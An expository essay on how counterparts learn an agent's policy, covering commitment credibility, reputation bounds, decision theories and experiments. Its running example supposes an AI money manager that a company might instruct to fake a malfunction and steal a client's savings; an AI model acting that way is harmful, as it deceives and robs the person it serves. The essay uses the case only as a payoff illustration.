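# How a counterpart learns an agent's policy, from past play or from its decision procedure, and what makes a commitment credible

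## What it means for another party to know your policy

In decision theory and game theory, a commitment is a promise or threat that an agent makes about its later conduct to change what another party, the counterpart, does now. It has no effect unless the counterpart believes it. The counterpart can come to believe it by extrapolating from the agent's past behaviour, or by working out how the agent makes decisions and predicting from that. Economists have built a large theory of reputation on past behaviour. Prediction from the decision process has interested mainly philosophers and computer scientists, who ask what changes when the parties a player deals with can see its reasoning or source code.

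### A game about trust

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, give a small example that contains most of the difficulty. Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company named Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If she hires it and the AI cooperates, the arrangement earns a profit of $50,000, which she and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to fake a malfunction and siphon off the savings and the profit together, $150,000 in all. Alice can also walk out, in which case nobody gains or loses anything. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

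| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice hires | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose Alice and Bobble play a one-shot game, meaning they meet only once and no one can reward or punish their choices in a later round. Bobble promises that its AI will cooperate. Once Alice has hired the AI, Bobble earns 25 if the AI cooperates and 150 if it defects, and the promise doesn't change these payoffs. A company that meant to steal would make the same promise, so Alice learns nothing from it.

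If she thinks the AI will cooperate with probability p, her expected gain from hiring is 25p − 100(1 − p), or 125p − 100. This is positive only when p is above 0.8, because she stands to lose four times what she stands to gain. Bobble's word alone gives her no reason to be that confident.

### Policies and the procedures behind them

Alice wants to know Bobble's policy, the rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it might face, including situations that never arise. If she walks out, nobody runs the AI on her money, but the AI still has a policy for the case in which she stays, and her decision depends on that unused part. Kovařík and colleagues use "policy" and "strategy" interchangeably, and either can include randomising, as when an AI cooperates nine times in ten.

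A decision procedure is the process in a mind or program that produces an agent's choices and so determines its policy. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, treat source code as a written specification of how a program will behave and compare it to a company's bylaws, which another company can read before dealing with it. Different procedures can yield the same policy. One program may cooperate because cooperation is hard-coded, another because it calculates the best choice each time and the result is always to cooperate. The difference matters to Alice only because she might be able to inspect a procedure, whereas a policy covers cases that nobody has yet observed.

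A best response is a strategy that earns a player as much as possible against a given strategy of the other side. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. If Alice hires with any positive probability, Bobble's best response is to defect, and her best response to that is to walk out, so no equilibrium includes hiring. In every equilibrium, Alice walks out, Bobble's AI would defect with a probability of at least 20% if she hired, and both sides earn zero when each could have earned 25.

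In that reasoning, each player takes the other's strategy as given. If Alice instead sees Bobble's policy before she decides, her action depends on it. She hires if the policy is to cooperate and walks out if it is to defect, so Bobble now compares 25 with 0 rather than with 150. In strategic terms, another party knows your policy when their action depends on it in this way, and this can benefit you considerably.

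Machine learning has a formal version of the same idea. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, normally assumes that the environment stays the same whatever policy the learner adopts. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) discusses "policy-dependent" environments, where the rewards, or the way one situation leads to the next, depend directly on the policy. It cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that in such environments, agents that learn by estimating the value of each action can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one that still looks best once the agent takes for granted that others expect it. Cooperation in the trust game is not ratifiable, because once the agent takes Alice's trust for granted, cooperating yields 25 and not cooperating yields 150. An agent that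 learns this way would therefore fail to settle on cooperation even if Alice saw its policy perfectly and rewarded it for cooperating.

### What a commitment is worth, and what makes it credible

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, define the Stackelberg strategy as the pure (that is, unrandomised) strategy to which a player would most like to commit. The Stackelberg payoff is what the player would then earn, with the other side seeing the commitment and responding to it. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, writes it for player 1 as

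max over a₁ of [ min over σ₂ in BR₂(a₁) of u₁(a₁, σ₂) ]

where a₁ is the action player 1 binds itself to, BR₂(a₁) is the set of player 2's best responses to it, and u₁ is player 1's payoff. The minimum deals with ties: if player 2 has several equally good replies, the formula counts the one that is worst for player 1. Put Bobble in the role of player 1. Binding itself to cooperate brings Alice in and earns 25, binding itself to defect drives her out and earns 0, so the Stackelberg payoff is 25.

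Lecture slides from the University of Toronto prove that such a first move cannot leave a player below its Nash payoff, provided the follower has only one best reply to the player's equilibrium action. The player can choose that action, and the follower's reply completes the equilibrium, so the player would choose a different action only if it led to a higher payoff.

The restriction to pure strategies matters here because a credible commitment to a lottery can leave the other side with almost none of the benefit. If Bobble could bind its AI to a lottery, and Alice could check the odds, Bobble would do best by having the AI cooperate just over 80% of the time. Alice would still hire, with an expected gain close to nothing, and Bobble would expect nearly 50 (0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 150).

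A commitment is credible when the counterpart has good reason to expect the agent to carry it out. In *Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) collected ways to create such a reason. The agent can remove its option to back out, as a driver does by going too fast to stop. It can hand the decision to somebody whose own incentives favour keeping the commitment. It can also attach a penalty to breaking its word, but the penalty must exceed the gain from doing so. In the trust game, Bobble gains 150 − 25 = 125 by stealing, so the fine must be above 125. With a fine of 100, stealing would still leave Bobble with 50 rather than 25, and Alice would still walk out. Schelling remarks that a corporation's "right" to be sued is really a power to make promises, because without it nobody could safely do business with the firm.

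Penalties require an authority able to punish and a way to tell whether punishment is due, and Alice may lack one or both. Bobble's AI would steal by pretending to malfunction, so if no court can distinguish theft from a genuine fault, the contract gives Alice little more assurance than the bare promise.

### Promises and threats

Schelling found it hard to distinguish promises from threats exactly, and eventually treated them as two aspects of one tactic, conditional self-commitment. Roughly, the other side welcomes a promise but would rather not face a threat. For him, someone who says he will fight if attacked, and would then want to fight, is giving a warning rather than a threat, because he is only describing his incentives. A threat needs a commitment behind it when the threatener would prefer, both before and after the event, not to carry it out.

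Suppose Alice tells Bobble, an AI, that if her money disappears she will bring a lawsuit that costs her more than she could recover. If Bobble believes her, it cooperates and she never files the suit. A threat costs the threatener money only when it fails and has to be carried out. A promise has to be kept when it works: if Bobble's promise persuades Alice to come in, Bobble must give up the 125 it could have gained by cheating.

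Schelling argued that a party that promises more than necessary loses the excess, while making a threat larger than necessary has no added downside as long as the threat works. An oversized threat becomes a liability if it is too extreme to believe, or if the other side might misunderstand or defy it. Observers can see a party keep its promises, but if its threats always succeed, it never has to punish anyone, and its record doesn't show whether it would have.

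Threats also depend on promises, more than the people making the threats tend to notice. Punishment deters only if it is less likely to follow good behaviour than bad. In Schelling's example, relentlessly hunting spies will not by itself induce them to come forward, because they also need a believable assurance of immunity if they do.

### How Alice could come to expect cooperation

Assume that no court will help and no penalty is available. Alice might still have grounds for thinking cooperation more than 80% likely.

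Alice could learn from past play by asking Bobble's earlier clients what it did and extrapolating from their answers. According to MIT's lecture slides *Reputation Effects* (2024), a long-lived player who always takes the Stackelberg action eventually leads a series of short-lived opponents to expect it, and they best-respond. Schelling had described the motive behind such trust, which is that each side sees that what it might gain by cheating once is worth less than the future agreements it would put at risk. What the AI does after Alice hires it can affect what later clients believe, but it can't change her decision to hire it, which she based on its work for earlier clients. If she is Bobble's only client, she has no record to consult and it has no later business to protect.

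Alice could instead model the decision procedure by examining the thing that will make the choice. In the version Kovařík and colleagues study, Bobble shares part of the AI's source code, and Alice can pay a programmer to run it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to see whether it cooperates. Critch and colleagues consider programs that search for mathematical proofs about each other's code. A player without access to anybody's code may still reason that a counterpart who thinks as it does will reach the same conclusion. These methods don't need past or future play, so they can work in a one-shot game. They do need access to the procedure or a good likeness of it, the ability to work out what it will do, and some assurance that the procedure Alice examines is the one that will later handle her money.

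### What "acausal" refers to

Writers on decision theory call this kind of prediction acausal, but the word is easy to misread. Alice gets her information through an ordinary chain of causes: Bobble sends her a file, she runs it on a computer, the result appears on a screen, and she forms a belief.

Suppose she tests the copy in the sandbox on Monday and hires the AI on Tuesday, and the AI decides what to do with the money on Wednesday. Wednesday's choice cannot cause the belief she formed on Monday, but the two agree because the copy and the AI in service carry out the same procedure on the same inputs. If that procedure led to theft, the copy would have stolen on Monday. An acausal link is a dependence of this sort between a choice and a prediction of it that holds because both follow from the same procedure.

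Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, explain the idea with pocket calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other, so anyone who reads the first display can be fairly sure of the second. They say that both calculators "subjunctively depend" on the function they compute. They count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence, so a scribe who copies down a calculator's answer depends on it both causally and subjunctively. If two calculators both happen to be pink, their colors do not depend on each other in either way, because the second would still be pink if the owner of the first had bought a green model.

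A sceptic can object that the test result and the later behaviour merely share a common cause, the file on Bobble's server, just as one storm produces both a falling barometer and a flooded cellar. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that calculators built by civilisations with no shared history would also give the same answers, and a common cause is hard to find in that case. Alice can predict equally well under either description. The dispute matters in practice only to the party being predicted, which has to decide whether to treat the prediction as varying with its own choice or as a settled fact.

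Some authors also use the word "acausal" for a far more demanding case, "acausal trade". The entry at LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, describes it as two agents benefiting each other by each predicting what the other wants, with no contact and perhaps no direct evidence that the other exists. The link between choice and prediction is acausal in both cases, but Alice and Bobble are in full contact, while agents in acausal trade must infer everything about each other from a distance.

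### The Prisoner's Dilemma and three theories of choice

Whether a predicted agent should let the link influence its choice is a question on which theories of rational choice disagree, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is the usual place to show it. Two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

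A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, but each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Suppose the players are psychological twins who sit in separate rooms and know that they reason alike.

Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would cause. It holds fixed everything the act does not cause, including the twin's choice and any prediction already made.

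Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had performed them. It weighs each outcome by its conditional probability given the act, whether or not the act causes that outcome.

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory, in which an agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and picks the output that would have the best results. When the agent compares possible outputs, it considers how everything that depends on the output would change, including what other copies of the function do and what accurate models of the function predict.

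A causal reasoner therefore defects against the twin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defends this verdict on the grounds that cooperating is evidence that the twin will cooperate but does not cause it to. If the two choices match with probability q, an evidential reasoner calculates an expected payoff of 2q − (1 − q) for cooperating and 3(1 − q) for defecting, so it cooperates when q exceeds two thirds. A functional reasoner facing an exact twin considers only two possible outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and cooperates because the first pays 2 and the second pays 0.

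Evidential and functional theory agree about the twins but disagree about correlations that involve no shared reasoning. In the standard example, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking is harmless. Evidential theory, on its usual reading, advises against smoking because choosing to smoke is evidence of having the lesion. Functional theory permits smoking, as causal theory does, because the lesion does not compute anybody's decision.

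All three theories agree that if Alice will read the code before she decides, Bobble should write code that reliably cooperates, because writing it causes her to trust it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point in defence of causal theory: it can be rational to cultivate a disposition even when the act it leads to is not rational. The theories disagree if Bobble can reconsider once it has the money. Causal reasoning then favours taking the 150, but if Alice's model of Bobble is accurate, she has foreseen this and walked out. Functional reasoning favours cooperating, because Alice's prediction depended on this very decision. Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker, two thought experiments about reliable predictors, raise the same issue.

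Functional decision theory asks what would follow if a function gave a different output for the same input. That supposition is logically impossible, because a function has only one output for a given input. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities exists, and they call this the theory's main drawback relative to causal decision theory.

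## How past play builds a belief about a policy

Suppose Bobble stays in business and meets a new client each day. Each client plays the trust game once, after reading the record of all earlier days. Every morning, before Bobble knows whether the client will hire it, it fixes what it would do with the money. That evening it truthfully publishes its choice, even if the client did not hire it.

### Extrapolating from frequencies

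The simplest way to use such a record is to count. The mathematician George Brown proposed a rule for this, called fictitious play, in 1951 as a method for solving games. A player expects the other side to choose each action as often as it has in the past, and chooses the best response to that forecast. The first client has no record, so suppose she starts with two imaginary days, one of cooperation and one of theft. After n days of cooperation and d thefts, the forecast of cooperation is (n + 1)/(n + d + 2). Without thefts, the forecast reaches 0.8 after three days and passes it after four, so the fifth client hires. Each theft takes four more days of cooperation to offset, because a client can lose four times as much as she can gain.

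Clients who count in this way are easy to exploit. Once the AI has cooperated for eight days, it can steal on the ninth and on every fifth day after that, and the forecast will never drop to 0.8. Bobble then averages 50 a day. The clients as a group gain nothing, because four of every five make 25 each and the fifth loses 100. Anyone who looked at the dates of the thefts would know which days to avoid. A client who only counts treats each choice as a draw from one fixed lottery, so she learns how often the AI steals but misses anything else in its policy, such as when it steals.

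### Updating over types

A Bayesian client starts with a list of policies Bobble might have and updates the probability she gives each one as the record grows. Game theorists call each possibility a type. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) divides types into payoff types, which pursue their own interests, and commitment types, which follow a fixed policy whatever the incentives. Suppose the first client gives a 1% probability to a commitment type that always cooperates and 99% to an ordinary Bobble with the payoffs of the trust game.

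Write μ for a client's current belief in the commitment type, and q for the probability with which she expects the ordinary Bobble to cooperate today. Her forecast of cooperation is

p = μ + (1 − μ)q

and if the AI does cooperate, Bayes' rule gives the next client a belief of μ/p. If the AI steals, the belief drops to zero and stays there, since the commitment type never steals.

If μ = 0.01 and q = 0.5, the forecast is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, and a day of cooperation nearly doubles the belief, to 0.01/0.505, or 1.98%. The size of the increase depends on what the client expected of the ordinary type. If she had been sure that an ordinary Bobble would steal (q = 0), one day of cooperation would have raised her belief from 1% to certainty. If she had been sure that it would cooperate (q = 1), she would have learned nothing about the type, but she would have hired it anyway. So clients learn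 from cooperation on the days when they doubt it will happen, and they refuse to hire only on such days.

Without the second type on the list, clients would be certain of Bobble's payoffs, and a thousand days of good conduct would not by themselves give them a reason to expect another. Mailath and Samuelson point out that an infinitely repeated game looks the same after any history as it did at the start. If Bobble is patient, there is one equilibrium in which clients hire until the first theft and never again, and another in which nobody ever hires. A theorist can call the good conduct in the first equilibrium a reputation, but the word then only describes an equilibrium the theorist has already picked.

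### The Fudenberg-Levine bound

Fudenberg and Levine proved in 1989 that a patient player earns close to the Stackelberg payoff in every Nash equilibrium if the other side gives any positive prior probability to a type that always plays the Stackelberg strategy. For the trust game with published choices, the main step of the proof takes a few lines.

Suppose the AI cooperates every day. If a client refuses, her forecast p was at most 0.8, because above that she would have hired. The AI cooperates all the same, so the next client's belief is μ/p, which is at least μ/0.8, or 1.25 times the old one. On days when the client hires, the belief cannot fall, because p is never more than 1. After k refusals, wherever they come in the sequence, the belief is therefore at least 0.01 × 1.25ᵏ. A probability cannot exceed 1, so

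k ≤ ln 0.01 / ln 0.8 ≈ 20.6

At most 20 clients can turn away an AI that always cooperates, no matter how long Bobble stays in business, and they aren't necessarily the first 20.

The argument makes no assumption about how the ordinary Bobble behaves, and it doesn't restrict what else the clients believe. Mailath and Samuelson note that clients may give significant probability to other, quite crazy types, because the only prior that enters the bound is the one on the imitated type. Lowering that prior from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the limit only from 20 refusals to 61.

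The hiring threshold matters more. In *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (Dalkıran and Yüksel, 2016), a firm's customers buy the expensive product if they think high effort is at least 50% likely. Each time a customer declines and the firm turns out to have made the effort, the belief that the firm is honourable at least doubles, so if that belief starts at 1%, there can be at most six such refusals. Bobble's clients are harder to win over because they can refuse even when they think cooperation is 79% likely, and they learn little from seeing cooperation they already expected.

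Mailath and Samuelson put the same reasoning in terms of prediction error, following a proof by Olivier Gossner. When a client forecasts cooperation with probability p and sees it, her error is −ln p. Over the whole record these errors total at most −ln 0.01, about 4.6, and each refusal adds at least −ln 0.8, about 0.22. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20.6 again. This version also covers types that randomise.

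Both versions need the evening reports. If clients saw only what the AI did with money it had received, a client's refusal would hide the AI's choice, and Mailath and Samuelson show that no useful bound would remain. Clients must also see the whole record. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (Pei, 2020) shows that the guarantee can fail when each buyer observes only a few past actions.

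### From lost clients to a payoff

What 20 refusals cost Bobble depends on its patience. Economists measure patience with a discount factor δ, the value today of a dollar that arrives one round later. They usually state long-run income as a discounted average,

(1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

where uₜ is the payoff on day t. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as a single day, so a steady 25 a day has an average of 25.

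In the worst case for Bobble, all 20 refusals come first, so it earns nothing for 20 days and 25 a day after that, an average of 25δ²⁰. At δ = 0.99 this is about 20.4. An ordinary Bobble can always secure that much by imitating the commitment type, so no equilibrium can leave it with less. If its clients had been certain that they faced the ordinary type, it could have earned zero in equilibrium. The guarantee falls to 3.0 at δ = 0.9 and rises to 24.5 at δ = 0.999, close to the Stackelberg payoff of 25.

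This result guarantees Bobble a minimum income but constrains its conduct much less. Li and Pei (2021), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, show that when a patient player can build a reputation, how often it takes the commitment action varies between equilibria, from always down to a minimum that depends on the payoffs. Their formula gives a minimum of 40% of days for the trust game. At that minimum, clients hire on half the days, and the AI cooperates on 80% of those days and on none of the others. Bobble still averages 25 while the clients only break even, so the theorem doesn't guarantee customers a share of the seller's return from reputation.

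### A reputation for cooperating most of the time

With a credible lottery that cooperates just over 80% of the time, Bobble could earn nearly 50 a day rather than 25. Suppose that clients have to learn such a lottery from the record, and that they give 1% to a type that cooperates on a random share c of days. If a client's forecast is only 0.8, the average error she makes about this type is

c ln(c/0.8) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/0.2)

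This quantity is the relative entropy of the forecast with respect to the true odds, and it is close to zero when c is close to 0.8. Dividing the total of 4.6 by it limits the number of refusals that Bobble should expect. Mailath and Samuelson also turn the limit into a guaranteed payoff. Applying their formulas to the trust game gives the following figures, where each row assumes a 1% prior on that row's type:

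| AI cooperates | Bobble's average once clients are convinced | Limit on expected refusals | Guaranteed average, δ = 0.99 | Guaranteed average, δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | 25 | 20 | 19.8 | 24.5 |
| 90% of days | 37.5 | 125 | 0 | 32.8 |
| 85% of days | 43.8 | 550 | 0 | 19.7 |
| 81% of days | 48.8 | 14,500 | 0 | 0 |

(The first row has 19.8 where the direct argument gave 20.4, because the general formula is slightly less tight.)

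The more profitable a lottery is for Bobble, the closer it is to the point where clients would stop hiring, and the longer clients need to distinguish it from a lottery at that point. Similarly, it takes many flips to distinguish a coin that lands heads 81% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time. At δ = 0.99, income a few hundred days away counts for little, and only the policy of always cooperating guarantees anything. At δ = 0.999, Bobble would do best, among these four, with a reputation for cooperating 90% of the time.

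### The chain-store paradox

So far Bobble has had no last day. Suppose now that everyone knows it will close after day 100, and that the clients are certain they face the ordinary type. The AI would steal on day 100, because no later client will read about it. The last client foresees this and walks out, whatever the record looks like. Nothing the AI does on day 99 can therefore affect day 100, so it would steal on day 99 as well, and that day's client walks out too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so no client ever hires the AI.

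Reinhard Selten published the version with threats, the chain-store paradox, in 1978. A chain has stores in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival does, the chain can share the market or fight a price war that hurts both sides. Intuitively, the chain should fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest. But Selten argued that it would share the market in the last town, where there is nobody left to frighten. Fighting in the town before would therefore deter no one, so the chain would share there too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first town. Selten accepted this logic but still expected deterrence to work in practice, which is why he called the result a paradox.

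Two pairs of economists, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, answered him in 1982. They supposed that the rivals have a small doubt about the chain and think that it might be a type that always fights. Kreps and Wilson found how large the doubt has to be. Let b be the probability of a fight at which a rival is indifferent between entering and staying out. With n towns left, counting the present one, the rival stays out if its belief in the fighting type is above

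bⁿ

In the last town an ordinary chain will not fight, so the rival stays out only if the belief μ is above b. In the town before, an ordinary chain has a reason to fight, because a fight makes the last rival more cautious. If the belief is low, the chain cannot fight every time, since a fight would then carry no information and the last rival would enter anyway. In equilibrium it fights just often enough that a fight raises the belief to b. By Bayes' rule the overall probability of a fight must then be μ/b, which is greater than b, and so keeps that town's rival out, when μ is greater than b². By the same reasoning, each earlier town multiplies the threshold for μ by another factor of b.

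Suppose a rival gains 80 if the chain shares the market and loses 20 if it fights, so b = 0.8. Suppose also that the chain has 100 towns and the rivals start with a 1% belief that it is the fighting type. Since 1% is above 0.8²¹ (0.0092) but below 0.8²⁰ (0.0115), rivals stay out while at least 21 towns remain, so the first 80 stay out and the 81st enters. An ordinary chain then fights with a probability of 69%, and if it does, the belief rises to 1.44%. It keeps randomising whenever a rival enters, until it gives way or reaches the last town. Once it gives way, the rivals know it is ordinary, and every later rival enters.

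The number is again 20 because the belief grows as before, by a factor of 1.25 for each test the chain passes. If the doubt were ten times smaller, deterrence would fail with 30 towns left instead of 20. Selten's chain had only 20 towns, so with these payoffs a 1% doubt would be slightly too small to deter even the first rival, but a 1.2% doubt would be enough.

There are no fights in the first 80 towns, so the rivals learn nothing and their belief stays at 1%. They stay out because they expect that even an ordinary chain would fight at this stage to protect its position. The record starts to matter only near the end, when rivals are willing to test the chain.

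### Why the ordinary type keeps its word

Unlike a commitment type, which needs no reason to cooperate, an ordinary Bobble cooperates only for the later income that the clients' belief will bring. Each day it cooperates, it gives up the extra 125 it could get by stealing. If clients would never return after a theft, and would otherwise hire every day, the future income it protects is worth 25δ/(1 − δ), which is 2,475 at δ = 0.99. This income equals the gain from stealing at δ = 5/6, so a less patient Bobble would steal even if every client were watching.

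With a fixed last day, this future income shrinks as the end approaches. On the day before the last, the only future income left is the 150 Bobble could steal from the final client. Cooperating is still worthwhile if that client will then hire with a probability of at least 125/150, or five in six. On the last day there is no future income to protect, so an ordinary Bobble has no reason to keep any promise. The final client should therefore hire only if she thinks it more than 80% likely that she is dealing with the commitment type.

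The same reasoning applies to threats. An ordinary chain fights a price war in one town to protect its profits in the towns still to come, and the threat weakens as fewer towns remain.

### Experiments with revealed records

People who play the Prisoner's Dilemma a known number of times cooperate far more than backward induction predicts. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson explained this in another 1982 paper, using a commitment type that plays tit-for-tat, cooperating with a partner who cooperates and defecting against one who defects. A selfish player can imitate this type until shortly before the end, and a partner who is unsure which type they face has reason to cooperate.

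Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Revealed reputations in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, tested the explanation by preventing selfish players from passing as any other type. Their subjects played ten-round games in which one partner moved first in each round and the other replied. Slides by Cox, Jones and colleagues (2011), in *Revealed Reputations in Finitely-Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemmas*, give the payoffs: 7 each if both cooperate, 4 each if both defect, and 12 for a lone defector, whose partner gets nothing. In the last round, a first-mover should therefore cooperate only if the partner is at least 4/7 likely to be the tit-for-tat type. With ten rounds left, the threshold is (4/7)¹⁰, so a belief of 0.4% is enough to start cooperating.

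At Ohio State University, 264 students each played five such games against different partners, without knowing that anyone would later see their choices. Then they played five more. For 134 of them, both partners could now see each other's choices from the first five games. For the other 130, the control group, only second-movers could see their partner's earlier choices. In the group of 134, a first-mover could therefore tell whether a partner had betrayed a cooperating player before, which a true tit-for-tat type would never do. According to the theory, trust in such partners should collapse from the first round.

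| | Second-mover's record hidden | Second-mover's record shown |
|---|---|---|
| First-movers' cooperation, games 1–5 | 43.2% | 42.9% |
| First-movers' cooperation, games 6–10 | 53.4% | 60.9% |
| Second-movers' cooperation with a cooperating partner, games 1–5 | 56.4% | 57.0% |
| Second-movers' cooperation with a cooperating partner, games 6–10 | 67.5% | 73.1% |

Cooperation rose in both conditions, and somewhat more where the records were open. The difference between conditions in the later games is weak evidence by itself, with one-sided p-values of 0.063 and 0.071 (0.126 and 0.141 two-sided). The conditions differed more clearly in the share of first-movers who usually opened with cooperation. In the later games this share was 86.6% where the records were open and 64.6% in the control group (p = 0.007), while in the earlier games the two groups had not differed significantly.

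Among the second-movers with open records, 38 had mostly played in ways that showed they were not tit-for-tat types. The theory predicts that all 38 would defect from the start of the later games, but only ten did. Seven cooperated up to some point and defected from then on, as imitators of tit-for-tat would. The other 21 mostly started by cooperating but did not follow that pattern. In the control group, 10 of the 25 players who had mostly defected from the start in the earlier games continued to do so, compared with 10 of 26 where the records were open. Opening the records seems to have changed these players' behaviour very little, though the theory predicts a large change.

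Cox and colleagues reject the reputation-building account on these grounds. They also found that wary first-movers became more willing to trust a partner whose record showed late betrayals. They propose a simpler account, in which people use the record to estimate how many rounds the partner will keep cooperating and try to defect shortly before that. They cite an experiment in which John Kagel and Peter McGee read the chat logs of teams playing the same kind of game. The teams discussed when their opponents would defect and planned to defect one round earlier, and the logs contained no sign that anyone was trying to pass for a different type of player.

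Such a reader is extrapolating from conduct, which is closer to fictitious play than to the reasoning of Kreps and his co-authors. A defender of that reasoning could reply that the test assumes a single commitment type. If first-movers also believed that some players cooperate for about eight rounds out of habit, a record with a betrayal in round nine would reassure them. This defence makes the theory fit the results, but only by adding a type chosen to match them. Cox and colleagues cannot rule out that fairness, or a wish to reward people for treating others well, played some part. Bad records still had an effect, as first-movers who had been trusting from the beginning cooperated for fewer rounds with partners whose records showed them to be defectors.

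In earlier work, Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1996) compared one-shot with finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and concluded that neither reputation-building nor altruism alone could explain their results. Some people cooperated in one-shot games, where reputation gives no reason to do so, and the model with altruism did not fit play in the repeated games.

People seem to learn the value of a record when others can choose whether to deal with them. In *Play it Again*, Kamei and Putterman (2016) let subjects pick their partners in a finitely repeated dilemma and restarted the game several times. When cooperation paid well and information was good, subjects invested more in a cooperative reputation after each restart. They also began defecting earlier as the end approached, a shift in the direction backward induction predicts.

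### The objection to assumed types

The bound and the chain-store solution both start from a player who follows a fixed policy whatever the incentives, but neither explains where such a player comes from. Mailath and Samuelson give a partial answer for types that always do the same thing. One can describe the type that always cooperates as a player with unusual preferences, who gets a payoff of 1 from cooperating and 0 from anything else. The clients only have to believe that such preferences are possible.

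Types that randomise are harder to defend. Pei (2020) shows in *Trust and Betrayals* that a player willing to randomise after every history would have to be indifferent among all outcomes of a single round. In a market, this would be a seller who bears no cost for providing quality and gains nothing from a sale. Yet the more profitable rows in the table above depend on clients believing they might face such a seller. Pei also objects that the model's predictions about everyone else depend on the commitment type's conduct, which is fixed by assumption and so doesn't change when payoffs or patience do.

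Pei's own model has no commitment types. Every possible seller gains by betraying a buyer's trust, and the sellers differ only in how much. Let a successful betrayal be worth 1 to the seller and honest service 1 − θ, where θ is the cost of being honest and only the seller knows it. Buyers want a probability of honest service of at least γ = c/(b + c), where b is what they gain from it and c what they lose by a betrayal. With Alice's numbers, γ = 100/125 = 0.8. If θ₁ is the lowest cost that buyers consider possible, the most that a very patient seller with cost θ can earn in equilibrium is approximately

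(1 − γθ) × (1 − θ₁)/(1 − γθ₁)

The first factor is the payoff the seller would get by binding itself to the best lottery. The second is the share of that payoff it can still get if it cannot bind itself.

Bobble gets 25 for cooperating and 150 for stealing, so its θ is 5/6, and the first factor is 1/3, or 50 in the original units. If its clients know its cost for certain, the second factor is 1/2, and Bobble can earn at most 25. If they think cooperation might cost Bobble only half of what it could steal (θ₁ = 0.5), the limit rises to about 41.7, and at θ₁ = 0.1 it is 48.9. The limit is the same however likely they think the low cost is, as long as they do not rule it out.

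To earn this much, Bobble has to repeatedly build up buyers' trust and then exploit it. In Pei's equilibria, even the lowest-cost seller betrays buyers now and then, so a betrayal lowers a seller's standing without ruling out that it has the lowest cost, and the seller can win the trust back. Sellers with costs between the lowest and the highest end up being honest in about 80% of the rounds in which buyers trust them, which is the minimum that keeps buyers coming.

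So a seller can profit from its reputation even if buyers believe that every seller is open to temptation. But the model without commitment types doesn't guarantee the seller a minimum payoff. Pei's formula gives the seller's payoff in its best equilibrium, and the same model has other equilibria in which buyers never trust the seller and it earns nothing. Levine and Fudenberg could rule out such outcomes only because they assumed that buyers see some chance that the seller would cooperate whatever it gave up by doing so. Pei adds that even this assumption doesn't rule them out when buyers move first and a refusal to buy hides what the seller would have done.

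## What a record of past play leaves unknown

So far, Bobble's evening reports to its clients have included what the AI would have done even on days when nobody hired it. Few real records contain that information. Suppose from now on that a client who walks out learns nothing about the AI that day, so later clients can read only what it did with money it received.

### Situations that never arose

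*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives the most encouraging general result about learning from play. In its model, players repeat a game forever, and each starts with beliefs about the others' strategies and updates them by Bayes' rule. If those beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others actually use, every player eventually predicts future play accurately. If the players also know their own payoffs and maximise them, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

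Compatible means, roughly, that a player gives some positive probability to anything that can really happen. Giving the true policy a probability of 1% is enough, for the same reason that only 20 clients could turn away an AI that always cooperated. The client who only counted thefts doesn't meet this condition, because she gave no probability to a policy of stealing on every fifth day. The condition can also be very hard to meet when players are unsure of each other's payoffs. In some simple games where each side tries to outguess the other, rational players almost never learn to predict each other even approximately.

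Even when the condition holds, players learn to predict only the path of play, the moves that occur. Two policies that differ only in moves that never come up leave identical records. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines a stable state that allows for this. Each player does what is best given its beliefs, which are correct about the path of play but may be wrong about everything else. Players see nothing that contradicts these beliefs, so they have no reason to revise them.

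The chain store's threat can deter rivals solely because of such an error. Suppose every rival thinks the chain is 90% likely to fight, but it would always share. With the same payoffs as before, each rival expects to lose an average of 10 by entering (0.1 × 80 − 0.9 × 20), so all hundred stay out. They correctly predict that no one will enter and the chain won't fight, and after the last town they know no more about its policy than they did at the start.

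Rivals can go on overrating a threat indefinitely, but they tend to discover when they have underrated one. If the chain would always fight but the first rival thinks a fight is only 50% likely, that rival enters, suffers the price war, and leaves evidence for the next one.

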